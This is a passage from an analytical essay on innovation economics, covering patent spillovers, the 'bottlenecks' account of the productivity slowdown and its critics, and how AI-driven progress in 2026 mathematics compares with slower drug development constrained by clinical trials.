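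The estimate is not very firm. In their 2021 draft, Liu and Ma estimated that the United States would gain more than 19.6% just by matching Japan's efficiency. The current figure also depends on how much knowledge is assumed to raise productivity, and halving that effect cuts the gain to 3.9%. The basic model assumes steady growth, so it can't show whether spillovers could make growth accelerate.

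### Links between science and technology

Patents also cite scientific articles. According to NBER's *The Social Value of Science and Innovation Investments and Sources of Breakthroughs*, 80% of the articles that other scientists cite at least once are linked to a patent by a chain of citations. This shows how connected science and patents are, but it is hard to tell from a long chain how much any one article helped.

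*Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger 2024) estimates that patents building directly on scientific articles are worth 4 to 42% more than other patents in the same technology, depending on the measure. The premium is 5 to 18% when comparing patents from the same firm, so part of the larger figure reflects differences between firms that use science and firms that don't.

Chen, Liu and Ma (2025), in slides also titled *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, combined science and patents in one network and found that scientific fields are generally more central than patent classes. The top field was radiochemistry in 1960, the World Wide Web in 2000 and machine learning in 2020. So the leading sources of spillovers can change within a few decades, even though the links between patent classes are stable. Some of the 2020 rankings are odd, with furniture 15th and artificial intelligence,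 which is listed separately from machine learning, 19th.

Science and technology form a feedback loop only if technology also helps science. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that theoretical and practical knowledge began to reinforce each other in the eighteenth century. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, looked for such a loop in about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. This period has no citations to count, so Koschnick used a language model trained on historical text to estimate how innovative each title was and how much it drew on other fields.

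In the early seventeenth century, works that drew more on the other kind of knowledge were either about as innovative as the rest or less so. From about 1740 they were more innovative, and this was true for both kinds of knowledge. Poetry, drama and a dozen other unrelated fields show no such pattern, and the result held when Koschnick had an AI model rewrite all the titles in a simpler style.

This is the most direct evidence here for a two-way loop. But unusually able authors may have both read more widely and written more original books, and Koschnick finds that Royal Society fellows and university-educated authors borrowed more from other fields. The estimates also don't show whether the loop was strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

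### Spillovers or shared causes?

Two fields can grow together without helping each other. If a government spends more on defence electronics, patenting may rise in both radar and chips, two fields whose patents also cite each other. A new market, such as smartphones, can do the same for batteries and screens.

Shared causes may have raised the estimate of β. Pichler and colleagues' main equation has no term for shocks that hit all fields in the same year. If fields never helped one another, but changes in patent law made all patenting rise and fall together, each field's growth would match its neighbours' and the estimate would be close to 1. The shuffled maps rule out this explanation for the correlation between neighbours, which compares fields over the same period, but they don't rule out shocks that hit only a group of related fields.

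Liu and Ma made the most serious attempt to separate cause from coincidence, using 95 American industries. A shared shock should make an industry's patents rise with earlier patents in both upstream and downstream industries, while knowledge should flow only from upstream. Their first test found a clear effect from upstream and none from downstream, as Acemoglu and colleagues had found with a similar test.

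The citation map has a correlation of only 0.32 with the map of which American industries buy from which. When both maps are in the same equation, only the citation links have a clear effect, so the effect doesn't seem to come from industries responding to their suppliers.

The third test uses state tax credits for research. These credits vary across American states, and industries do their research in different states, so a change in one state's credit changes the cost of research more for some industries than for others. Liu and Ma used these differences to predict upstream patenting, and found that downstream industries patented more when tax changes had encouraged research upstream. The test could still mislead if linked industries cluster in the same states and benefit from the same credits, though controlling for each industry's own research spending should remove part of this problem.

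The tax test gives an elasticity of 0.58, close to the 0.56 from the simple correlation. But its standard error is 0.27, so the 95% range is about 0.06 to 1.1. Industries probably do help each other, but the effect could be small or very large. In a version covering many countries, the estimate is 0.23, and the range is almost zero to 0.45.

### What citations and patent counts miss

Patent citations are an imperfect record of what inventors learned. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) notes that inventors cite more than they used to and that citation habits differ between fields. Some applicants leave out earlier work, or cite it mainly to protect their own inventions or block competitors.

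To avoid these problems, they linked fields by similar wording in 6.5 million patent abstracts from 1976 to 2021. They found larger effects than with citations, so citation habits probably don't explain the basic result. This method also has a weakness, because fields that describe similar things may face the same shocks.

The results partly support Kurzweil. Fields have come to depend on one another more in recent decades, as he would expect. But research productivity fell over the same period, so the stronger links didn't offset whatever was making research harder. A burst of invention in neighbouring fields also raised a field's own patenting for only about five years.

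The biggest limitation of patent counts is that they don't measure performance. A new bottle cap counts as much as the cobalt oxide electrode that made lithium-ion batteries practical. Counting later citations helps somewhat, and Liu and Ma's main results hold when they do so. But Pichler and colleagues leave open how patenting translates into lower costs, and Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues note that the link between patents and productivity is unclear for whole economies.

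Converting from patents to performance raises the estimate of b in the growth equation. Suppose a technology's performance doubles each time its stock of patents quadruples. An estimate of 0.06 to 0.15 for patents then becomes 0.12 to 0.30 for performance. If doubling performance takes sixteen times as many patents, the range is 0.24 to 0.60. Because b stays above 0 in both cases, the conversion can't turn steady growth into explosive growth. But a field that looks close to the threshold when measured in patents can be far short of it when measured in performance.

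## Whether uneven progress slows the whole economy

Patent records suggest that inventors benefit when the fields they draw on advance. But those fields rarely advance at the same pace, and since the 1970s computing and electronics have advanced much faster than most others. If a new product needs better parts from several suppliers at once, uneven progress could produce less growth than balanced progress at the same average rate.

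### The productivity slowdown

Between 1990 and 2010, the number of patents granted each year in the United States rose from 99,000 to 208,000, and about 80% of the increase was in information technology and electronics. Productivity growth did not show a matching rise. It slowed after the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. The table gives average yearly productivity growth for private businesses outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs*.

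| | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Output per hour | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

The slowdown is less visible in income per person, which stayed near its 2% growth trend partly because the share of Americans with jobs grew between the 1970s and 2000.

### A model of lopsided progress

*Bottlenecks*, by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson, offers an explanation that fits both the patents and the productivity figures. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each innovation raises an industry's productivity by a fixed percentage, and that how often innovations arrive depends on how advanced the industry's suppliers are:

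rate of innovation = H(α₁h(A₁) + α₂h(A₂) + …)

Each A is a supplier's productivity, and each α is the share of the industry's purchases that comes from that supplier. The functions h and H always rise, so a more productive supplier never hurts the industry. If h flattens out as A increases, further progress in an already advanced input adds little, so it matters how evenly progress is spread across inputs.

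One version of this equation is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula from the section on the slowest link, applied to the pace of innovation instead of the amount of output. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and an industry buys equally from two suppliers. If both have a productivity of 100, the industry innovates at a rate of 100. If one has 150 and the other 50, the average is still 100, but the rate falls to 75. Raising the weaker supplier from 50 to 60 would then add about 11 to the rate, while raising the stronger one from 150 to 160 would add about 1.

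If h instead gets steeper, an industry's best suppliers set its pace, and uneven progress helps. Acemoglu and colleagues think it is realistic for h to flatten, because of cases like the car battery, but they use data to test which version holds.

### What the study found in 462 industries

They used productivity figures for 462 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007, in five-year periods, along with 42 other industries from 1987. Government tables of what each industry buys from the others gave them the supplier shares. Their basic estimate for manufacturing is

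industry's TFP growth = 0.81 × (average of suppliers' growth) − 0.74 × (variance of suppliers' growth) + other terms

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it rises quickly as suppliers' growth rates diverge. The table applies the equation to an industry that buys equally from two suppliers. All growth figures cover five years.

| Growth of supplier A | Growth of supplier B | Average | Effect on the buyer's growth |
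|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | +8.1 points |
| 20% | 0% | 10% | +7.4 points |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | +15.6 points |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | +21.9 points |
| 150% | 0% | 75% | +18.9 points |

The first two rows show that a small imbalance does little harm. In the last row, faster progress by supplier A makes the buyer worse off, which cannot happen in the model. This result appears because the equation is an approximation that becomes inaccurate when one supplier gets very far ahead. Computer and chip makers may well have reached growth of 150% in five years, or about 20% a year, since computing power per dollar was rising by about 45% a year. The estimate hardly changes when extreme cases get less weight, but multiplying it by the very large variance that computers create could still overstate the harm.

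In Acemoglu and colleagues' preferred version, which allows each industry its own trend, doubling the variance goes with about 0.9 percentage points less growth. That is a large effect, because the average industry's TFP grew by only 1.8% over five years.

The variance across manufacturing industries has roughly tripled since the mid-1970s. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate what would have happened if the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–1987 level. Manufacturing TFP growth in 1997–2007 would have been 6.5% instead of 3.3%, enough to remove most of the slowdown. (These also seem to be five-year rates, equal to about 1.3% and 0.7% a year.)

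The size of this effect depends on how the industries are weighted. In an April 2023 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues weighted them by value added instead of sales. With those weights, actual growth in the same decade was −1.6%, and it would have been 3.1% without the extra variance. The estimated harm is large either way, but worryingly, even the sign of actual growth depends on the weights.

The calculation also assumes that the same average progress could have been spread more evenly. But if chips improve faster than valves because chip research is easier, moving researchers from chips to valves would reduce the average. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to say which division of research would be best.

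### Which industries were the bottlenecks?

The industries that pulled furthest ahead between 1997 and 2007 included computers, computer storage and semiconductors. The worst bottlenecks included drug manufacturing, basic chemicals, electronic connectors, circuit-board assembly and turbine generators. Among large industries, makers of surgical instruments, gas engines and industrial valves were among those held back most by uneven progress across their suppliers.

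If the ten fastest industries had grown 20% less, and the slower half enough more to keep the average the same, manufacturing's total factor productivity growth would have been 0.6 percentage points higher. The estimate in the draft was 1.1 points. Chicago Booth Review's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* (2023) suggests public funding for batteries as an example of how governments can help a lagging industry.

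The list of bottlenecks consists of the industries where faster growth would most reduce the variance among suppliers. It doesn't show that any valve maker was waiting for a better chemical or connector, as car makers were waiting for a better battery.

### Checking for common causes

Shared causes are a problem here, as in the patent studies. A fall in American car sales, for example, could hurt car makers and their weakest suppliers in the same years. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used productivity growth in France, Germany and Britain to predict growth among American suppliers, and kept only the predicted part, which a purely American shock should not affect.

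The estimated effect of the variance barely changed, from −0.88 to −0.90. But the estimate became much less precise, with a 95% range from about −0.15 to −1.66, partly because the foreign data cover only 29 broad industries. The method also can't remove shocks that hit all four countries, such as a worldwide boom in electronics.

Another test was for a slow-moving common cause. If one were responsible, the variance among suppliers in the next five years might also predict slower growth in an industry today, but it does not.

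A test using customers was less reassuring. When each manufacturing industry is allowed its own trend, uneven growth among an industry's customers is associated with slower growth in that industry almost as strongly as uneven growth among its suppliers (−0.53 against −0.63). The model doesn't explain this. Many industries buy from and sell to the same partners, so the two effects are hard to separate, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that customers may matter too.

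They repeated the analysis with patents in 633 technology classes, using citations instead of purchases to identify each class's sources. A large increase in variance among the sources (one standard deviation) is associated with patent growth about 4 percentage points lower over five years, compared with an average of about 9%. They found a similar pattern among individual firms, though one version of that test gave the opposite sign.

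The patent result depends heavily on computing. Without the broad category that contains computers, the estimate shrinks from −0.96 to −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. The productivity result holds without computers and electronics, but is much less precise. Computers and electronics also account for most of the rise in variance through the 1990s, so the study may mainly show what happens when one group of industries gets far ahead of the rest.

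### Better data, opposite result

John Fernald, an economist who specialises in measuring productivity, discussed the study when it was presented. In *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, Fernald and Piga (2023) object that the study doesn't explain the main changes in productivity growth since the Second World War. They attribute this to its manufacturing dataset, which looks very different from other datasets.

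The timing doesn't fit the bottleneck explanation neatly. Acemoglu and colleagues find slow growth and a large effect from bottlenecks in 1997–2007, but TFP in private business as a whole grew faster in 2000–2007 than in any other period in the first table. Their estimates also begin after the slowdown of the early 1970s.

Fernald and Piga then repeated the analysis with better but less detailed industry data. In those data, uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. Fernald and Piga call the bottleneck explanation an intriguing conjecture that falls "short of proven fact".

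Broad categories could hide bottlenecks. If fast-improving chips and slow-improving connectors are both classed as electronics, their average rate of improvement may look adequate even while computer makers wait for connectors. But this is probably not the whole explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues still find that uneven progress slows productivity growth when they combine American industries into 30 groups, and when they study 30 broad industries across nine countries. From the international data, they estimate that rising variance reduced total factor productivity growth between 1992 and 2007 by 30% in Finland and 60% in the Netherlands.

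Errors in price data could create a false bottleneck. If chips improve by 50% but statisticians record 70%, the chip industry looks further ahead of other suppliers than it is. A computer maker that spends 30% of its costs on chips also appears to use more inputs than it does, so its recorded TFP growth is about 6 points too low. The data would show more uneven suppliers and a slower buyer, even if nothing was holding the buyer back. Fernald and Piga corrected one other problem in the data, odd figures for each input's share of costs, and this strengthened the bottleneck result.

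The benefit of a fast-improving supplier is also hard to separate from the harm of uneven progress among suppliers. Suppose one supplier doubles its productivity and the others don't improve. For an industry that spends 5% of its budget on that supplier, average productivity growth across suppliers, weighted by spending, is 5% and the variance is 0.0475. For an industry that spends 10%, the figures are 10% and 0.09. The average and variance rise almost in proportion, so estimates of their separate effects depend on small differences between industries. With a few dozen industries instead of 462, a handful could change the sign of an estimate.

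The heaviest users of computers may be that handful. In a 2014 abstract quoted in Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald's Calculations than He Does* (2014), Fernald said the slowdown of the 2000s was in industries that make information technology or use a lot of it, and described it as a return to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains. If those industries did well while their computer suppliers improved even faster, uneven progress would have coincided with fast growth. But Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier research on manufacturing in which heavy users of information technology grew no faster than other industries, and if anything more slowly. The two sides therefore disagree about both how to measure bottlenecks and whether computers made their users more productive.

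The study makes it plausible that uneven progress slows some industries, but the result changes sign in better data, so it can't support the claim that bottlenecks explain most of the slowdown.

### Rival explanations

Ideas may be getting harder to find, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argue. If this were the only explanation, each improvement would take more research even in industries whose suppliers advance evenly, and there would be no reason to expect a surge when lagging industries catch up. Both explanations can be true, because progress will become more uneven if research gets harder more quickly in drugs than in chips.

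Growth may also be higher than official statistics show. If so, better price measures should show faster growth, and the gap between the better and official figures should have widened when recorded growth slowed. In a 2026 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues compare consumer prices with the producer and import prices used in industry statistics. They estimate that official figures understate TFP growth by 1.4 percentage points in durable manufacturing, which includes computers and machinery, and by 0.3 points in the rest of manufacturing.

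But they find that official figures slightly overstate growth outside manufacturing, where most Americans work, so the correction for the whole economy is much smaller. Acemoglu and colleagues add that statisticians missed a lot of growth after the Second World War too, when many new consumer goods appeared, so mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if it got worse. Mismeasurement is a more serious problem for the bottleneck study, which relies on manufacturing data.

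Slow adoption is the third explanation. Firms may need years to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a J-shaped curve, in which measured productivity first suffers while firms spend on training and new ways of working, then rises as the investment pays off. Unlike the bottleneck explanation, this one predicts that gains will eventually arrive even if the slow suppliers stay slow, starting with the firms that reorganised early.

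Unlike rival explanations, the bottleneck explanation predicts that among industries that use computers equally heavily and have been reorganising for equally long, those whose suppliers have progressed most unevenly will grow more slowly.

Part of the slowdown may have none of these causes. If Fernald is right that the boom around 2000 was exceptional, growth after it was normal. The post at Equitable Growth offers a different interpretation of Fernald's own estimates. In those estimates, potential output grew by 3.2% a year from 2003 to 2007 and by 1.45% afterwards, which suggests that the 2008 recession caused much of the slowdown.

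### Has the predicted takeoff begun?

Acemoglu and colleagues end by predicting that productivity in the whole economy should take off if lagging industries start to improve faster, a prediction they call "perhaps even rash". Such a takeoff would strongly support their explanation, especially over the view that ideas are running out.

American productivity has grown faster recently. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%. Since the end of 2019, growth has averaged 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

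The lagging industries do not seem to have caught up. Output per hour in manufacturing has grown only 0.3% a year since 2019, and it fell slightly in the latest year. In nondurable manufacturing, which includes drugs and chemicals, it fell 1.0%. These are broad categories, so a few industries on the bottleneck list may have done much better. But the condition for the takeoff has not clearly been met, so the recent figures neither confirm nor refute the prediction. The improvement since 2019 must have come mostly from outside manufacturing.

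TFP, which leaves out most of the gain from buying more equipment, grew by about 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, according to the index in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The Indeed Hiring Lab concludes that capital spending, including spending on AI, contributed more to the growth of output per hour in 2025 than gains in efficiency did. We would expect this early in a J-shaped curve, but also if the investment never pays off.

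Official figures for hours worked may also be too low. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) warns that they may miss some unauthorised immigrants who are still working, which would make output per hour look too high.

AI could widen the imbalance before it reduces it. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI produces drafts quickly but leaves people with the slow work of checking them. One of Frey's examples is a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, which are far behind today's, so it is weak evidence about programming now. The argument is stronger in fields like law and medicine, where mistakes are harmful and hard to detect.

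A better test would extend the detailed industry data, which end in 2011, to the present. Lithium-ion batteries became good enough for mass-market cars around 2011. If the bottleneck explanation is right, industries that buy many batteries should have sped up more since then than similar industries that buy few.

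## Mathematics and medicine compared

A mathematician needs little besides reasoning and a way to check it, while a drug maker also needs cells, animals, patients and years of waiting for results. AI has made reasoning and computation much cheaper, so comparing the two fields can help answer the question. If medicine is turning into an information technology, as Kurzweil claims, both fields should speed up a great deal. If the slowest link sets the pace, mathematics should speed up much more than medicine, which still depends on trials.

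### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The proof settles a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as its speed grows without limit. OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The work took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about as many hours as one person works in 440 years.

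On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out.

AI agents also turned long human proofs into code that a computer can check. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math took 24 days to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. A team led by Georges Gonthier had spent six years formalizing one 255-page part of that classification, finishing in 2012. Axiom's agents were roughly 5,000 times as fast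 per page, though they could build on a much larger library of checked mathematics.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| September | Fermat's Last Theorem checked by computer | dozens of agents, 11 days |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem solved | 10,000 agents, 88 hours |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases hundreds of proofs | 722 papers |
| 26 October | Classification of finite simple groups checked by computer | dozens of agents, 24 days |
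| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis proved | 17 million lines of code |

All four named results are in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel cannot check whether the theorem stated in the code is the one people have in mind, so someone has to compare the two statements.

For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy, because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of it that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the library's statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland reported on the day of release that one of them took less than 28 minutes (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A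 day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

### What limits mathematics now

Nobody understood the proof at that point (*Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, from the German news site KIberblick, 2026). Alpöge had published only the code and a four-page note (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000 (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Reading 60,000 pages at ten pages every working day would take about 24 years. Alpöge suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary, so a much shorter one may exist.

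OpenAI's October release created a similar problem on a larger scale. The company withdrew three of the 722 papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported that mathematicians would probably need months or years to take stock of the release, and that about 42% of the papers came with Lean proofs at that stage. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, said that human experts still have to read the Lean code to check that its statement matches the paper's, and that some of the code seemed to prove less than the paper did. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, suggested treating the papers as something like raw data.

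How much the shortage of readers matters depends on what people want from a proof. Sometimes they only need to know that a statement is true. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then for every x above about 2,657 the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than

√x × ln x / (8π)

For x = 10³⁰, the estimate is therefore accurate to about one part in five trillion. This guarantee no longer depends on an unproved assumption, and nobody had to understand the new proof to get it.

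But mathematicians also study proofs to learn methods to use elsewhere, and they can do this only as fast as they can read. AI systems might learn the methods directly. Human reading speed would then limit what people know, but the number of solved problems would keep rising. The results from September to November show no sign that the supply of proofs has slowed while people catch up.

So far the benefits outside mathematics look small. Aircraft designers already solve the Navier–Stokes equations approximately on computers, and knowing that some extreme flow can blow up won't help them design a better wing. A field can therefore speed up enormously without doing much for neighbouring fields, at least in the first few months.

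### Eroom's law

Medicine's tools have already been improving rapidly for decades. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a nearly 200,000-fold drop. Chemists also learned to make hundreds of times as many new compounds per year, and robots made it far cheaper to test them against proteins.

Drug development still became less efficient. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) calculated that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, falling about 80-fold in total. They called this *Eroom's law*, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

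Scannell and colleagues offered four main explanations. New drugs have to beat the old ones, which remain on sale as cheap generics. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since songwriters would struggle if everyone owned the Beatles' records for free and never tired of them. Regulators also became more cautious, because they add safeguards after each disaster and rarely remove them. Companies with large profits tended to add staff and projects without much regard for the return. Finally, the industry overestimated the benefit of testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein instead of testing fewer in animals and people, as earlier researchers had done.

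The last explanation matters most for AI. In a 2016 paper, Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled drug discovery as a search with an imperfect test. They found that raising the correlation between the test's results and patients' outcomes by 0.1 could be worth as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. AI could therefore help a great deal if it predicts more accurately which molecules will work in people, but it may repeat the disappointment of the 1990s if it only gives chemists more molecules to choose from.

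The decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending stopped around 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved about 23 new drugs a year from 2001 to 2010 and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. Research spending also grew a lot, so drugs per dollar have recovered only slightly. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, attributes the change to better information about the causes of disease, more work on rare diseases and more flexible regulators.

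Cheap sequencing probably contributed to the better information. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials to approval if human genetic evidence links its target to the disease. This spillover from sequencing to medicine took many years to appear. It was large enough to help halt a decline, but far smaller than the fall in sequencing costs.

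### A drug's timeline

In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each step in developing a drug takes and how many projects survive it.

| Step | Years | Projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 | 80% |
| Pick the most promising ones | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improve them | 2 | 85% |
| Test safety in cells and animals | 1 | 69% |
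| Phase 1: safety and dose in a small group of people | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2: first real evidence on whether it works | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3: large trials against a placebo or existing drug | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulators' review and launch | 1.5 | 91% |
| Total | 13.5 | 4% |

Companies therefore start about 24 projects for each drug that reaches patients. If AI did all the work in the top three rows instantly, the total would fall from 13.5 years to 9, so by Amdahl's law development would get 1.5 times faster. More recently, the industry group BIO found that trials and review took an average of 10.5 years for drugs in 2011–2020, and that only 7.9% of the drugs entering trials won approval. With those durations, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.4 times faster.

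Faster discovery also brings only a one-time gain. Each drug arrives four and a half years earlier, but the number arriving each year doesn't rise unless companies run more trials or a larger share of them succeed.

AI might improve the success rate too. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished Phase 1 succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 that had finished Phase 2. The Phase 1 result is clearly better than usual, but the Phase 2 result is close to the ordinary rate, and ten drugs are too few to detect a modest improvement.

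The next table combines Paul and colleagues' success rates and costs for each step. Costs are in 2008 dollars and include failed projects, but not the cost of tying up money for years.

| | Years | Drugs entering trials per approval | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 13.5 | 8.6 | $873 million |
| Discovery is instant and free | 9 | 8.6 | $654 million |
| Also, 85% pass Phase 1 and 40% pass Phase 2 | 9 | 4.6 | $539 million |
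| Also, every drug passes every trial and the review | 9 | 1 | $252 million |

If drugs were perfect, the same budget would produce about 3.5 times as many drugs. That would undo less than two of the more than six halvings in Eroom's law, because companies would still have to pay for the trials. Each drug would also still take nine years.

A higher success rate saves time when researchers have to learn from one failure before they try again, as often happens with poorly understood diseases. If companies tested one drug at a time, trials and review would take an average of about 30 years per approval at the original success rates, 22 years at the rates in the third row, and 8 years if nothing failed. Real waits are shorter than the first two figures because companies test many drugs in parallel.

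### What AI has changed in drug development so far

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins. Laboratory tests showed evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to all five intended targets, although specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs worked. Specialised tools had achieved similar rates by 2023, but a model built for general reasoning can now do much of the work. This is the kind of spillover Kurzweil predicted, although a protein that attaches to its target has completed only the stage in the top row of the timeline.

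The drug rentosertib has got much further. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target, a protein involved in lung scarring, and to design the molecule. The company started the project in 2019 and had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months instead of the usual four and a half years. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group, though each group had fewer than 20 people.

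Insilico dosed the first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if all goes well. The total would then be 10 or 11 years, close to the 13.5-year timeline minus three years of discovery. AI sped up the steps it could do, and the others took about as long as usual.

AI developers are entering drug discovery themselves. Anthropic has announced its own programme for neglected diseases, but R&D World reports that the company did not say what it would do with promising candidates, which would next need expensive trials.

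### Estimates for each field of science

Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones, discussed earlier) argued in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In November 2026, he, Johannes Hermle, Lukas Althoff and colleagues quantified this in Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery*, which draws on 207,000 research sessions with Claude.

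*一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a study that divided research into 7,262 tasks and surveyed 528 scientists. The article gives the study's estimates of how much each field could multiply its current research output.

| Field | Every researcher makes full use of today's AI | AI does all nonphysical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.0 | 15–16 |
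| Computer science | 2.0 | 15–16 |
| Art | 1.35 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.4 | 3–4 |

In the last column, chemistry, biology and materials science reach only three or four times their current output. About 40% of working hours in these laboratory fields go to physical tasks, compared with about 4% in most other fields.

The upper limit of 16 comes from the assumptions that a researcher costs $95 an hour, an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to do an hour of the researcher's work. That work then costs $6 instead of $95, or about a sixteenth as much. If the agent's hourly price halved, the limit would double.

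The gain of three or four times for laboratory fields is higher than Amdahl's law allows. If 40% of the work stays as it is, the law limits the gain to 2.5 times, however cheap the rest becomes. To exceed that limit, scientists have to replace some experiments with extra thought, for example by simulating a hundred compounds and making only the best one. The production formula from the section on the slowest link gives a gain of about 3.3 times if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experimenting is 0.5 and thinking gets 16 times cheaper. If thinking cost nothing, the gain at the same elasticity would be about 6 times.

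These estimates probably overstate the gain for medicine, because they count working hours rather than elapsed time. Following patients for two years may take only a few hours of each researcher's week, but saving those hours won't shorten the two years. For mathematics, the estimate may be too low if we count proofs and too high if we count results that people understand.

Surveys suggest that the bottleneck is already moving to experiments. Mihai Codreanu, Alex Imas and colleagues (2026) found in *AI in Science* that scientists think AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half of the 637 researchers surveyed said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Experiments are now in a similar position to English weaving in the 1780s, when spinning machines made more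 yarn than weavers could use.

AI still does little of the physical work in science. Interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) found it peripheral in laboratories and in the field, where scientists rely on careful handling and improvised repairs. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages. Yet 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These findings cover how scientists spend their time and what they expect, which is weaker evidence than a count of discoveries.

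### How the slow steps could get faster

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, as cpwalker recounts in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. Amodei accepted that clinical trials are slow but argued that this is partly because most drugs barely work, so it takes a large trial to tell whether they help.

Stronger drugs can be tested in smaller trials. Under the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.25 needs about 256 patients per group, while one four times as strong needs 16. Smaller trials are cheaper and fill sooner, but they make safety harder to establish. A company has to treat about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side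 effect that affects one patient in a thousand.

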